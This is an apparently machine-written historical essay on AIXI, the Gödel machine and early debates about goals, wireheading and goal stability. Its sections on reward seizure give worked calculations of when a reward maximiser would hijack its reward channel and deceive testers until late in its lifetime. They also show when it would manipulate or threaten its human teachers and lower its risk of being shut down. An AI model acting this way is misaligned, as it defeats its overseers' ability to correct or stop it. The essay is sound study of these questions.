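# How the designers of AIXI and the Gödel machine answered objections about goals, 2000–2012

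## Universal agents and the objections about their goals

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal artificial agent that has unlimited computing power, starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, and tries to maximise a number. Marcus Hutter introduced it in a 2000 technical report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Researchers call such an agent universal because its definition covers every environment in a very wide class, usually all computable ones, whereas a chess program can only play chess. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial.

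Both men worked at IDSIA, an AI institute just outside Lugano, Switzerland. So did Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on universal agents there and later co-founded DeepMind. Hutter presented the report at IDSIA on 5 April 2000 and, over the next two years, in Munich, Boston, Amsterdam and elsewhere.

The critics mostly wrote elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped to found the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued in book-length web documents and by email, mainly on two mailing lists: SL4, about the far consequences of technology, and the AGI list, about artificial general intelligence. From 2009 much of this discussion moved to the group blog LessWrong. The two camps could also meet in person at the AGI conferences, which began in Memphis in March 2008. The record of the dispute is therefore partly in papers and partly in email archives.

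Critics worried about how a very capable maximiser might change its own goal, or what it might do in pursuit of a bad one. They seldom disputed the mathematics. To judge these worries, one has to see where the goal appears in the formula.

### The cycle, the prior and the formula

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2007), a survey that Hutter finished in January 2003, starts from an agent and an environment that take turns. In cycle k the agent outputs an action aₖ, the environment returns a perception, and cycle k+1 begins. Each perception consists of an ordinary observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. Hutter models both the agent and the environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine reads what the other writes, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot access. This means that nothing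 in the environment can inspect or damage the agent's workings, which is not true of any real machine.

The reward distinguishes the agent from the other machine. Hutter includes it because people will be the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The agent maximises the sum of future rewards, not just the next one. If the only reward in chess comes at the end of a won game, an agent that looks one move ahead has nothing to guide its choice of move.

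If the agent knew its environment, it could choose the best action at every turn by working out the environment's possible responses to each action and averaging the rewards. Because it does not, Hutter gave it a prior, a set of starting probabilities, which he adapted from work Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The agent considers every program that could be producing its perceptions. It gives a program of length n bits the weight 2^−n, the chance that n coin flips would spell it out, so shorter programs count for more. A 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. As perceptions come in, the agent rules out the programs that contradict them and keeps the rest.

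This works very well for pure prediction. Solomonoff proved that the sum of the squared differences between the prior's forecasts and the true probabilities, over an endless sequence, is at most about 0.35·K plus a constant, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true process. For a process that takes a thousand bits to describe, the total squared error is at most about 350 plus the constant, however long the sequence runs.

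AIXI puts this prior inside the planning calculation. With braces to hold what each sign ranges over, the action in cycle k is:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q : q(a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Here q stands for a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) for its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, would return exactly the perceptions o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Since the actions and perceptions before cycle k have already happened, any program inconsistent with them is excluded. The bracket contains the rewards from cycle k to cycle m, the last one that counts. The alternating Σ and max signs in front of it represent planning ahead. Each Σ, together with the weights, averages over the environment's possible replies, and each max selects the best action,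 on the assumption that the agent will choose it when its turn comes. "Arg max" returns the action that leads to the highest total.

Suppose only two programs exist, q₀ with 3 bits and q₁ with 5, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The agent lives for ten cycles, and its first action determines its reward in all of them. Under q₀, action 0 brings a reward of 1 in every cycle and action 1 brings none. Under q₁, the rewards are reversed. Action 0 then scores 10/8 + 0/32 = 1.25, and action 1 scores 0/8 + 10/32 ≈ 0.31, so AIXI chooses action 0. If q₁ is the true program, the agent finds this out after one cycle but can no longer get any reward.

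If each cycle instead offers a fresh choice, starting with action 0 scores 10/8 + 9/32 = 1.53, because a reward of zero would rule out q₀ and AIXI would switch to action 1 for the other nine cycles. Starting with action 1 scores 9/8 + 10/32 = 1.44. AIXI still starts with action 0, but a wrong first guess now loses one reward instead of ten, because AIXI can learn from its mistakes when the environment lets it recover from them.

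The only real choice left open is m, the agent's lifetime. Hutter shows how this choice can go wrong with an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l days of unbroken work and is rewarded only for holidays. If its lifetime is fixed, the best plan is one long stretch of work followed by one very long holiday. If its lifetime is infinite, working a little longer first is always better, so the agent never stops working and its total reward is zero, even though its goal is perfectly known.

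### AIXI-tl

Nobody can run AIXI, because no procedure can carry out the sum over all programs in finite time. Hutter therefore built a computable relative, AIXI-tl, which competes only with programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. The obvious plan is to run them all and take the best answer. But to find the best answer, each program must also print an estimate of the future reward that its plan will earn, and a program that simply printed an enormous number would win every time. Hutter's remedy is to demand a proof:

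1. Before its first action, AIXI-tl writes out every string of a fixed length P and checks whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. That means that in every cycle, after any history, the program's estimate is no higher than the reward it can expect under the universal prior.
2. It keeps the programs for which it found such a proof and discards those longer than l bits.
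3. In each cycle it runs all the survivors on the history so far. If a program has not answered within t steps, AIXI-tl sets its estimate to 0.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate, reads the next perception, and goes back to step 3.

AIXI-tl takes about t·2^l steps per cycle. For programs of only 100 bits, the factor 2^l is already above 10^30. The proof search runs only once but adds about P²·2^P steps, and P is normally much larger than l because a proof about a program has to contain the program. Hutter proves that, in every cycle, no program within the bounds and with a short enough proof can justify a higher estimate than AIXI-tl does.

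He also lists the gaps. A program that acts worse but proves more beats one that acts well but cannot prove it. The winner may also change from cycle to cycle, so programs must be able to take over each other's unfinished plans, which is hard.

### What "optimal" meant, and what is left of it

In his survey Hutter called AIXI "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". The results behind the phrase differ a good deal in strength.

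Hutter ranked policies (complete rules for choosing actions) by their expected reward under the universal prior. AIXI comes first by construction, because it is defined to maximise that quantity. Legg and Hutter later turned the same idea into a score for machine intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is the upper bound of that score by definition. Neither AIXI nor the score is computable.

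According to a theorem from 2002, AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

The boldest claim is that no program could solve or learn things significantly faster than AIXI. In the survey, this is "Claim 9", where Hutter writes that he *expects* AIXI to be universally optimal. He acknowledged that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove". The trap in the toy calculation comes from his HeavenHell example, which he used to show that no agent can approach the best possible average reward in all environments. In a companion example, only one of a very large number of actions earns any reward, and any agent may have to try nearly all of them before finding it.

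All of these senses of optimality take the reward as given. The optimal agent collects the most reward, and whether that reward reflects anything worth having depends on the people or devices that send it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from the sum of rewards to other utility functions, which assign a value to whole histories, provided that they meet a continuity condition. Somebody still has to supply the function, so even a strong proof of optimality could not have answered an objection about goals.

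The proofs of AIXI's optimality turned out to be weak. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that repeats the same action forever. If some rival did at least as well as a given policy in every environment and better in at least one, there would be a first history after which the two acted differently. One can then build an environment that replays this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action matches the given policy's and 0 forever if it doesn't. This environment is computable, so it belongs to the class, and the rival does worse in it. Every policy has such "buddy environments", so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

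Their other main result concerns the prior. A program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it, roughly as a text's length depends on its language. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction, since a different one adds only a constant number of errors, but it can matter enormously for an agent that acts. In the toy calculation, AIXI would take action 1 first if q₁ took 3 bits and q₀ took 5 on the chosen machine.

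Leike and Hutter take this to the extreme with what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, they give a large share of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. While the agent follows the policy, nothing it observes counts as evidence against this environment, so AIXI keeps following the policy unless its expected future reward is already close to zero. For example, a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly receives an average reward of 1/3 per cycle. With the matching prior, AIXI sticks to this policy and does worse than coin-flipping.

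They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine. That conclusion still stands, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also reports that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally. The paper credits AIXI with "self-optimization", meaning that its average reward approaches the best possible, but no policy has that property in the class of all computable environments, as the HeavenHell example had already shown. More exploration helps, but BayesExp, an agent modified to explore more, has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites a 2011 proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, meets one of the strongest standards in the field, which requires an agent's choices to eventually come close to the best possible in every environment.

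This limits what both sides of the dispute over goals can claim. A defender cannot use AIXI's optimality to argue that it would avoid some foolish action. But a critic who is certain that AIXI would seize control of its own reward is assuming that its prior makes the attempt look worthwhile. With a dogmatic enough prior, the agent would never try.

### Four objections

The complaints about goals are easy to run together, and a reply to one of them often leaves the others where they were. There are four:

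1. Signal capture: the agent gets control of the signal that stands for its goal, and the task goes undone. The usual name for this is wireheading.
2. Goal change: an agent that can rewrite itself alters its own goal, by accident or on purpose.
3. Goal specification: nobody can write down the right goal, or guarantee that the machine has it.
4. Self-representation: the agent cannot represent itself as a part of the world, so it reasons badly about its own future, its copies and its destruction.

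The objections do not all apply equally to AIXI. Signal capture is possible because the reward comes from outside the agent, as Hutter conceded in a short passage of his survey. The theory does not address goal specification and leaves the choice of reward to others. Goal change cannot happen inside the formalism, because the sum rₖ + … + rₘ is part of AIXI's definition and no action can affect the private work tape. That objection applies instead to the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code. Self-representation is a problem for AIXI because each hypothesis q is a program and AIXI is not computable, so no hypothesis describes a world that contains AIXI. Specialists call this the grain of truth problem, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* still lists it as common in the field.

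Most of these worries are older than their current names. Yudkowsky announced a first version of his long document on Friendly AI to the Extropians mailing list on 18 April 2001, and listed wireheading among its topics (Yudkowsky 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), came out in June. In it, he used "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however far the systems advance. The book deals more with how to design goal systems than with what the goals should be (Alignment Forum, summary of *Creating Friendly AI*).

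One section opens with a passage from Douglas Lenat's 1983 paper on his program Eurisko, which invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by their worth. One new rule soon reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. Another rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be removed, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko removed. Lenat ended the cheating by protecting a small core of code from changes by the rest of the system.

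Yudkowsky called this "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI", and he described it as a system wrecking its own goals (goal change) or spreading content that exploits the goal system (signal capture). Hutter's proof requirement in AIXI-tl blocks the Eurisko trick among candidate programs but does not protect the reward channel. Yudkowsky thought that a sealed core would work for a young AI but not in the long run, because a system that improves itself must eventually improve its goal system too. He proposed instead that the AI should treat any change to the goal system as suspect, for reasons it understands, and relax this restriction as it gets better at predicting the results.

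This sounds circular, since the goals would be the reason for protecting the goals. Yudkowsky answered by separating what a goal is about from the code that stores it. A man who collects hamburgers because otherwise he would have fewer hamburgers is reasoning in a circle, but a man who values his intelligence can refuse a lobotomy for that reason without circularity, even though his frontal lobes take part in the decision.

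Some people doubted that a self-modifying system's goals could remain stable. In an SL4 exchange on the question, *Re: supergoal stability*, one participant insisted that people who see a self-improving mind as drifting randomly will never build a friendly one, because they miss the forces that keep it from drifting.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gave the idea its first well-known general form. Steve Omohundro presented the paper in Memphis on 3 March 2008 and later put the transcript online as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He predicted that such systems will come to express their goals as utility functions, and will then protect those functions from modification and the instruments that measure utility from corruption.

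In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom credited Omohundro and refined the argument. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom called this "goal-content integrity". It applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will constantly revise its subgoals, and it has exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal so that others can trust its promises, or because others care what its goals are. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, or drop part of its utility function if storing that part would take more resources than its likely importance justifies.

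The name "goal-content integrity" dates from 2012, but the reasoning is the same as that of the man who refuses the lobotomy, and the problem it addresses goes back at least to Eurisko. In 2001 the fear was that a good goal would not survive self-improvement. In 2012 Bostrom paired goal-content integrity with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together they imply that a bad goal would be just as durable as a good one, so the objection about goal specification became the most important.

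How far this applies to AIXI depends on its goal. Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect their measuring instruments, which seems right if the goal concerns something in the world that the instrument only measures. AIXI's goal is to maximize the number on its reward channel. By Bostrom's argument, a machine with this kind of goal would resist any attempt to give it a different one, but it would not resist a change in where the numbers come from.

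## Hutter on agents that seize their own reward, 2000–2012

Hutter himself discussed this weakness in the survey he finished in January 2003. Under the heading "Mortal embodied agents", he asked what would change if a reward-maximising agent controlled a robot in the real world. One of his answers was that it might manipulate the people who reward it. He reprinted the passage almost word for word in his book on AIXI. It is short, but critics were still quoting it in 2012, usually to disagree with it.

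### The passage of 2003

Most of the agents in the survey's examples have no body. They predict sequences, gamble, or search for the lowest value of a function. A robot, however, has hardware that can break. Hutter thought that maximising reward would mostly lead a robot to maintain itself, because a faulty robot does its task worse and earns less. Learning to keep the battery charged is harder. A robot may work perfectly until the battery is nearly flat, then stop and earn nothing more, so it never gets the chance to learn from the mistake. Hutter concluded that such a robot needs some built-in abilities to keep it alive. Animals survive with the help of reflexes, an internal reward tied to the state of their organs and, in some species, a protected childhood.

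Hutter also wrote that if agents rewarded by people are intelligent enough, they may get more reward by psychologically manipulating their human "teachers" or by threatening them. He called this "a general sociological problem" that successful AI will cause and that is not specific to AIXI, since any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us. Where there is nobody to manipulate, for example where the reward serves a robot's survival, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". Hutter thought AIXI would probably resist, "just as most humans don't take hard drugs", because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long term.

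Hutter mostly conceded the objection. His prediction that AIXI will resist applies only to direct hacking, in a setting without people it could manipulate. He predicted no resistance when the reward comes from a person with a button, which is the case his critics cared about. He wrote that the agent may manipulate or threaten that person, and said no more about it.

Hutter was right that the problem is not unique to AIXI, since an ambitious machine of almost any design might find it useful to manipulate people. But its reasons for doing so would depend on its design. An agent whose goal is a clean factory gains nothing by persuading the owner to write down a higher cleanliness score, unless the score affects the factory. AIXI's goal is the score itself, so it values a reward of 1 equally whether it gets it by lying or by doing good work. The problem is therefore common to agents that maximise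 a reward someone else sends them, and AIXI is the purest example.

Hutter's argument about hacking has a gap. AIXI maximises reward, and survival matters only because a dead robot earns none. If hacking doubled the robot's reward and left its chances of survival unchanged, hacking would be "unlikely to increase its long-term survival", as Hutter put it, but AIXI would still do it. His conclusion follows only if hacking reduces the chances of survival enough to outweigh the extra reward. He has to rely on the comparison with drugs for this premise, since hard drugs do have catastrophic consequences.

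The example of the flat battery makes Hutter's case even harder to defend. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about the world, and it cannot learn from a fatal mistake. If hacking the reward were as deadly as running out of power, AIXI would have to learn this beforehand, perhaps from a teacher or from what had happened to other machines. Hutter had just explained why a robot that starts from scratch may not do so in time.

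### The 2000 report and a message from 2002

The passage seems to have been new in 2003. Hutter's 2000 technical report ends with two miscellaneous remarks, on simultaneous moves in games and the choice of inputs and outputs. The survey includes both and adds remarks on encrypted messages and mortal robots.

The two versions give nearly the same advice on training. Hutter said he had written little about it because it is not specific to AIXI, and that "a serious discussion would be out of place". He called it a truism that it is important to evaluate the agent's output in a reasonable way. He also suggested starting with simple tasks and rewarding about half of the outputs (in 2003, "approximately the better half"), so that each reward carries as much information as possible.

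This division of labour is defensible in a paper meant to define intelligence. But AIXI's entire goal comes from that evaluation, and the truism does not help once the agent is more intelligent than its evaluator. Hutter knew this could happen, and remarked in the survey that learning from people does not keep the agent "from becoming more intelligent than the environment".

On 24 April 2002, nine months before he finished the survey, Hutter wrote to the Everything list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist, and said he would be pleased to see his theory discussed there. The cryptographer Wei Dai (2002) raised this problem the next day in *Re: decision theory papers*. Dai wrote that an intelligent being presumably wants something other than a large number, so in Hutter's model its real goals must be encoded in the environment, in whatever evaluates its decisions.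 He argued that unless the evaluator is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will exploit its weaknesses and collect rewards without achieving anything real. "You can see an example of this problem in drug abusers," he added. In his view, assuming a clever enough evaluator would only move the problem elsewhere.

Dai wanted to move the evaluation into the agent. The theory would then need a way to state goals about the inner state of the environment as well as what the agent perceives, because people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. He expected this to be very difficult, since there was hardly any theory to build on.

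Hutter does not seem to have answered. A LessWrong commenter, evidently Dai, later recalled making the argument in 2002 and said that Hutter "didn't respond", and no reply has come to light. Only the dates and the shared example suggest that Hutter's drug comparison of January 2003 was a belated reply, and drugs are an obvious comparison for anyone writing about rewards. Dai was also thinking of the people who take drugs, whereas Hutter was thinking of the majority who don't. If Hutter did mean it as a reply, it did not address Dai's question, which was about an evaluator that the agent can outwit.

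### When the drug argument works

A small calculation shows when an agent would behave as Hutter predicted. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step for doing its task honestly, or the maximum of 1 per step if it seizes the reward channel. Suppose also that each reward counts 1% less than the one a step earlier, a discount factor of 0.99. (Discounting is a common alternative to the fixed lifetime m in AIXI's formula, and it keeps the sum finite when the future has no end.) The discounted rewards for honest work then add up to 0.6 + 0.6·0.99 + 0.6·0.99² + … = 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60.

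If the agent seizes the channel, someone may shut it down at each step, with probability p, and it then receives no more reward. The agent collects a reward of 1 now and, if it survives, faces the same prospect one step later, so the value of seizing the channel is V = 1 + 0.99·(1 − p)·V. This gives V = 1/(1 − 0.99·(1 − p)). Seizing the channel and staying honest are worth the same when p ≈ 0.0067, or about one chance in 150 per step, and Hutter is right only if the risk is higher than that. At a risk of 1% per step, seizing is worth 50.3, which is less than honesty, and at 0.5% it is worth 66.9, which is more.

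For any discount factor g and honest reward h, the agent seizes the reward channel if the risk is below the break-even value of (1 − g)·(1/h − 1)/g.

| Discount factor | Honest reward per step | Break-even shutdown risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.074 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.0101 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.0067 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.0011 |
| 0.999 | 0.6 | 0.00067 |

A patient agent is less tempted to seize its own reward, which supports Hutter's emphasis on the long term. An agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward is also less tempted, since it has little to gain. But Hutter's training advice leaves the agent with more to gain. If the teacher rewards about half of the outputs, honest work yields about 0.5 per step, and the agent will accept a risk of up to 1% per step to seize the reward instead.

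A small risk that never goes away also deters the agent far more than a large one it runs only once. If the only danger comes when the agent seizes its reward, and an agent that gets through this is safe for good, seizing is worth 100 times the chance of success, so the agent will try unless the chance of failure is above 40%.

AIXI's formula does not discount future rewards. It adds up the rewards until a fixed last cycle, which is worse for Hutter's argument. If the agent has a lifetime of 1,000 cycles and a 1% risk of shutdown per cycle after a seizure, honest work throughout earns 600. The best plan is to work honestly for 949 cycles and seize the channel for the last 51, which earns about 609.5. By then the agent has little future reward left to lose. In the last cycle it would accept any risk, because it collects the reward before anyone can punish it. Such an agent could pass every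 test for most of its life while planning the seizure.

So far p has been fixed, but a capable agent could change it. Lowering the risk from 0.5% to 0.1% raises the value of a seized channel from 66.9 to 91.0, so the threat of shutdown, which was supposed to keep the agent honest, also gives it a strong reason to stop people from switching it off. A plan to work honestly for 50 steps, bring the risk down to 0.1% in that time, and then seize the channel is worth about 79 at the start, compared with 60 for permanent honesty.

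None of these numbers describes a real machine. AIXI would act on its own estimate of p, which depends on its prior. But the calculation shows that Hutter's "probably" holds only if the risk is high enough and lasts, and the agent cannot reduce it.

### Addicts, bricks and a partial proof

AIXI is not much like a person who refuses heroin. Heroin's long-term consequences are so bad largely because the drug damages the user's body and judgement, but seizing a reward channel need not damage anything. In Hutter's model, nothing in the environment can reach AIXI's private work tape, so it would plan as well after the seizure as before. It could charge its battery, repair its joints and watch the door while receiving a reward of 1 in every cycle. Most people also have reasons to avoid drugs that have nothing to do with pleasure, such as their children or their work, but a reward maximiser would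 value those things only for what they contribute to its reward.

Tim Tyler, an independent writer on machine intelligence, gave drug addicts as an example of wireheading in *The Wirehead Problem*. The term comes from experiments in which researchers wired up the brains of rodents. In an essay on AIXI, Tyler also disputed Hutter's argument that the agent would refuse to wirehead itself, and the commenter who was evidently Dai agreed with Tyler.

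On LessWrong, Tyler quoted Hutter's remark about a general sociological problem and suggested a different ending for it. He wrote that one might now say that pure reinforcement learning agents will cause the problem, "which illustrates why we should not build them". He accepted Hutter's premise and drew the practical conclusion that Hutter left out, which is that if every agent of a certain kind tends to manipulate its teachers, designers have a reason to look for another kind. Tyler also thought AIXI would be inclined to take control of its own reward and make sure nobody got in its way.

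Tyler did not think wireheading was inevitable. In *Learning What to Value*, a Usenet thread about a paper by Daniel Dewey, Tyler (2011) wrote that systems like Dewey's were likely to wirehead "unless special care is taken". He saw some advantage in building the part that judges success into the agent, because the designer can then give the agent its goal directly. An agent with an outside judge has to work out the goal from a stream of rewards. But he admitted that this might not make much difference to wireheading.

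Curt Welch, arguing with him in the same thread, expected an arms race between the intelligence of machines and the tricks that keep them from wireheading. One trick he suggested was to entangle the reward with the rest of the machinery, so that an agent that tampered with it would break itself before it could collect anything. The drug argument would work for such a machine, because the tampering itself would do the damage and the agent could not avoid it by outwitting its guards. But someone would have to build the machine that way, and AIXI's definition does not include such entanglement.

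The same commenter recalled a presentation in which Roko, a LessWrong contributor, illustrated the critics' case by describing how AIXI gets rid of all the humans, then "gets a brick, and puts it on the reward button". The commenter had first credited this to Yudkowsky and then corrected himself. In the calculation, the brick keeps the reward at 1, and p is not zero because of the humans.

AIXI would seize its reward button and remove people only if it discovered that the button determines its reward, believed that it could take the button and keep it, and judged removing people safer than deceiving or pleasing them. A clever enough agent might meet all these conditions, but a weak one would probably do better to please its users, since it could lose everything if an attack failed. Carl Shulman, who worked with Yudkowsky, acknowledged on LessWrong that nobody had offered a proof of what a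 real-world version of AIXI would do.

Hutter addressed the question again in 2010, when taking questions after his talk at the AGI-10 conference. According to Tyler, who cited the recording, Hutter said he could prove that AIXI would not wirehead in some cases, though not in all. Tyler did not report which cases. Such proofs may not be hard to find. In the calculation above, for example, honesty is provably the best course whenever the risk stays above the break-even point and the agent cannot change it. But a proof of this kind would not cover the case that worried the critics, in which the agent is clever enough to lower the risk.

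Many others shared Hutter's expectation that an intelligent machine would decline to seize its own reward. Yampolskiy (2013) surveyed the literature and concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational, self-improving machines above a certain level of ability, "despite opinion of many that such machines will choose not to wirehead".

### What Hutter conceded: the dispute of 2012

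By 2012 a different account of Hutter's position was circulating. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had published a critique of the Singularity Institute, complaining that it neglected "tool" AI, software that works out a plan and shows it to a person instead of carrying it out. Yudkowsky argued in a long reply, with contributions from Shulman and Luke Muehlhauser, that safety depends on a design's mathematics and not on what people call it, and that anyone who reads AIXI's equations properly can see that it will try to control its reward channel.

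Yudkowsky added that most would-be designers respond to this sort of criticism by saying that it isn't what they meant. He named Hutter as a rare exception, who had specified his agent so clearly that, after some discussion with people from the Institute, he realised that AIXI "would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button".

Yudkowsky's account goes well beyond Hutter's 2003 passage. Hutter had written that intelligent agents *may* threaten their teachers and that AIXI *may* hack its reward, but he had expected it to resist the hacking. Yudkowsky now credited him with believing that AIXI *would* take the button and also kill people. He used the anecdote as an example of a designer who had followed his own mathematics to an unwelcome conclusion.

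A LessWrong user who knew Hutter slightly thought the quotation did not sound like him and wrote to ask about it. Hutter replied that he had no time for blog discussions but knew the quotation was going around. "I never said that," he wrote. "These are mainly open questions." He referred the user to his 2012 review of his theory and his article from the same year on whether intelligence can explode, and gave the user permission to correct the record.

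The user had also asked Yudkowsky how to proceed, and Yudkowsky told him to post the information. Yudkowsky said he had noticed that Hutter tended to "unconvince himself of things and require reconvincing", and that people often believe they have always held their present opinions. He thought this could explain everything. He also admitted that he might have misremembered the conversation and then given Shulman a false memory of it. He proposed that he and Hutter start over and record a public dialogue, so that others could check what was said.

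Yudkowsky recalled "pretty strongly" that Hutter had responded to the worry by inventing the Azathoth Equation, a variant of AIXI with extremely steep discounting. It would stay in its box pressing its own button as long as it did not expect anyone to disturb it in the next five seconds. Yudkowsky said he would be surprised if Hutter had forgotten it.

The idea makes sense as a safety measure. With a discount factor of 0.5 in the earlier model, honest work is worth 1.2 and a seized channel about 2, so the agent seizes the channel almost regardless of the risk. But cutting the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% raises the seized channel's value by less than 1%, compared with 81% at a discount factor of 0.99. The impatient agent therefore wireheads at once but has almost no reason to bother anyone who isn't about to interrupt it. It would also be useless, because it would only press its button.

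It is also nearly the opposite of the drug argument. Hutter's 2003 defence depends on the agent being patient enough to give up an immediate reward for the sake of its future. A patient agent is slower to take a risky button, but it gains much more from making the button safe. If Hutter did propose the equation, he was then assuming that AIXI would seize its reward and trying to make that harmless.

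Shulman wrote on LessWrong that Yudkowsky's informal argument, that AIXI would accept a device feeding it maximal reward, had "convinced the AIXI originators". Another LessWrong user took this to mean Hutter and asked for a source. Shulman recalled overhearing part of a conversation between Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber, not Hutter, a few years earlier at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference. Schmidhuber had resisted the argument at first and later agreed, and Shulman said the resistance might have been a misunderstanding. He thought what he had heard was consistent with Yudkowsky's story, but he did not claim to have heard Hutter concede anything.

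This leaves Yudkowsky as the only witness to Hutter's reported change of mind. He gave no date or place for it, and he mentioned his one specific detail, the Azathoth Equation, only after he had heard of Hutter's denial. He suggested that Hutter had unconvinced himself, which is possible, but that would explain any denial, so it isn't evidence that Hutter conceded. The confusion over who described the brick also shows how easily remarks about AIXI were attributed to the wrong person. Hutter's flat denial is first-hand, but it also relies on memory.

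The public record favours Hutter, as far as it goes. The New Atlantis (2009) covered his talk at the Singularity Summit live on 3 October 2009. According to its rather sceptical reporter, Hutter presented his formalism as a way to help answer whether an advanced intelligence would like drugs, procreation or suicide, and whether it would be benevolent or want to assimilate everyone like the Borg. In the report, he doesn't mention that AIXI would kill its users, as he might have been expected to if he had already accepted that it would.

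The review that Hutter recommended in his reply also supports him. In it he imagined releasing a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain into society, and wrote that some of the questions this raises must be rigorously investigated before anyone risks the experiment. He asked whether the robot would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, and answered "Likely no", because it would die and its long-term reward would be small. But he also cited a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about agents that can falsify their own observations. He listed the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward, without saying how likely this was. He also asked whether pure reward maximisers are "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers" or will be friendly, but gave no answer. He described many of the questions on his list as essentially unexplored.

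Hutter's reply in 2012 matched what he was publishing at the time. From 2003 to 2012, what he wrote about hacking hardly changed, apart from that reference to Ring and Orseau. A collection of AGI-list messages on his website, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, deals mostly with how much computation his theory needs and does not mention seized rewards. This is weak evidence that he saw computation as the more pressing complaint.

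Hutter could still have agreed with Yudkowsky in a private conversation, perhaps only for the sake of argument. The Azathoth Equation is the best lead, because an email or a set of notes containing it would show that they had discussed the problem in detail. But it would not settle what Hutter believed, since people often propose fixes for problems they don't expect to occur. Without such a document, the claim that he had accepted AIXI would kill its users remains unproven.

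Hutter did later endorse part of it in print. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which he co-wrote, states that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks, "given its eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". It cites Ring and Orseau for this, whose paper appeared after Hutter's talks with the Institute had supposedly convinced him.

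## The 2003 mailing-list debate over AIXI-tl

In early 2003, about when Hutter finished his survey, Yudkowsky told the AGI mailing list that he knew of a task on which AIXI-tl, the computable version of AIXI, would do worse than a human. Shane Legg tried to guess what it was. Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, doubted that any such task existed. The discussion then moved to Novamente and to whether anyone should try to build a superhuman AI before having a theory of how to make it moral.

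### The terms of the challenge

Yudkowsky required his task to be "intuitively fair", physically realisable and similar to important real-world situations. Humans had to be able to solve it by a kind of rational thinking that AIXI-tl can't do. Reward alone would determine whether humans or AIXI-tl had done better, so the task was "not a Friendliness-related issue".

That last condition made the challenge more threatening to Hutter's theory than any complaint about stolen rewards. An AIXI-tl that seizes its reward button is successfully doing what it is defined to do. But if a human can collect more reward than AIXI-tl, the claim that AIXI-tl is optimal seems flawed. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) had called AIXI-tl "still superior to any other time t and space l bounded agent". A human brain has finite speed and memory,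 so it should count as such an agent if t and l are large enough, and Yudkowsky wrote about "tl-bounded" humans.

He also made a stronger claim, that humans can easily solve a certain class of physically realisable problems for maximum reward, but that AIXI itself, as far as he could tell, cannot solve them even in principle. Goertzel replied, "I don't see this, nor do I believe it."

### Legg's guess

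Legg guessed that the task involved Gödel sentences. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, a true statement that the system cannot prove. The statement amounts to the claim that the system has no proof of it. Legg imagined giving AIXI-tl a series of mathematical statements, including Gödel sentences, and rewarding it for each one it correctly judged true or false. He suspected this was "too Penrose like" to be the answer. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human mathematicians can see the truth of Gödel sentences in a way that no computer can.

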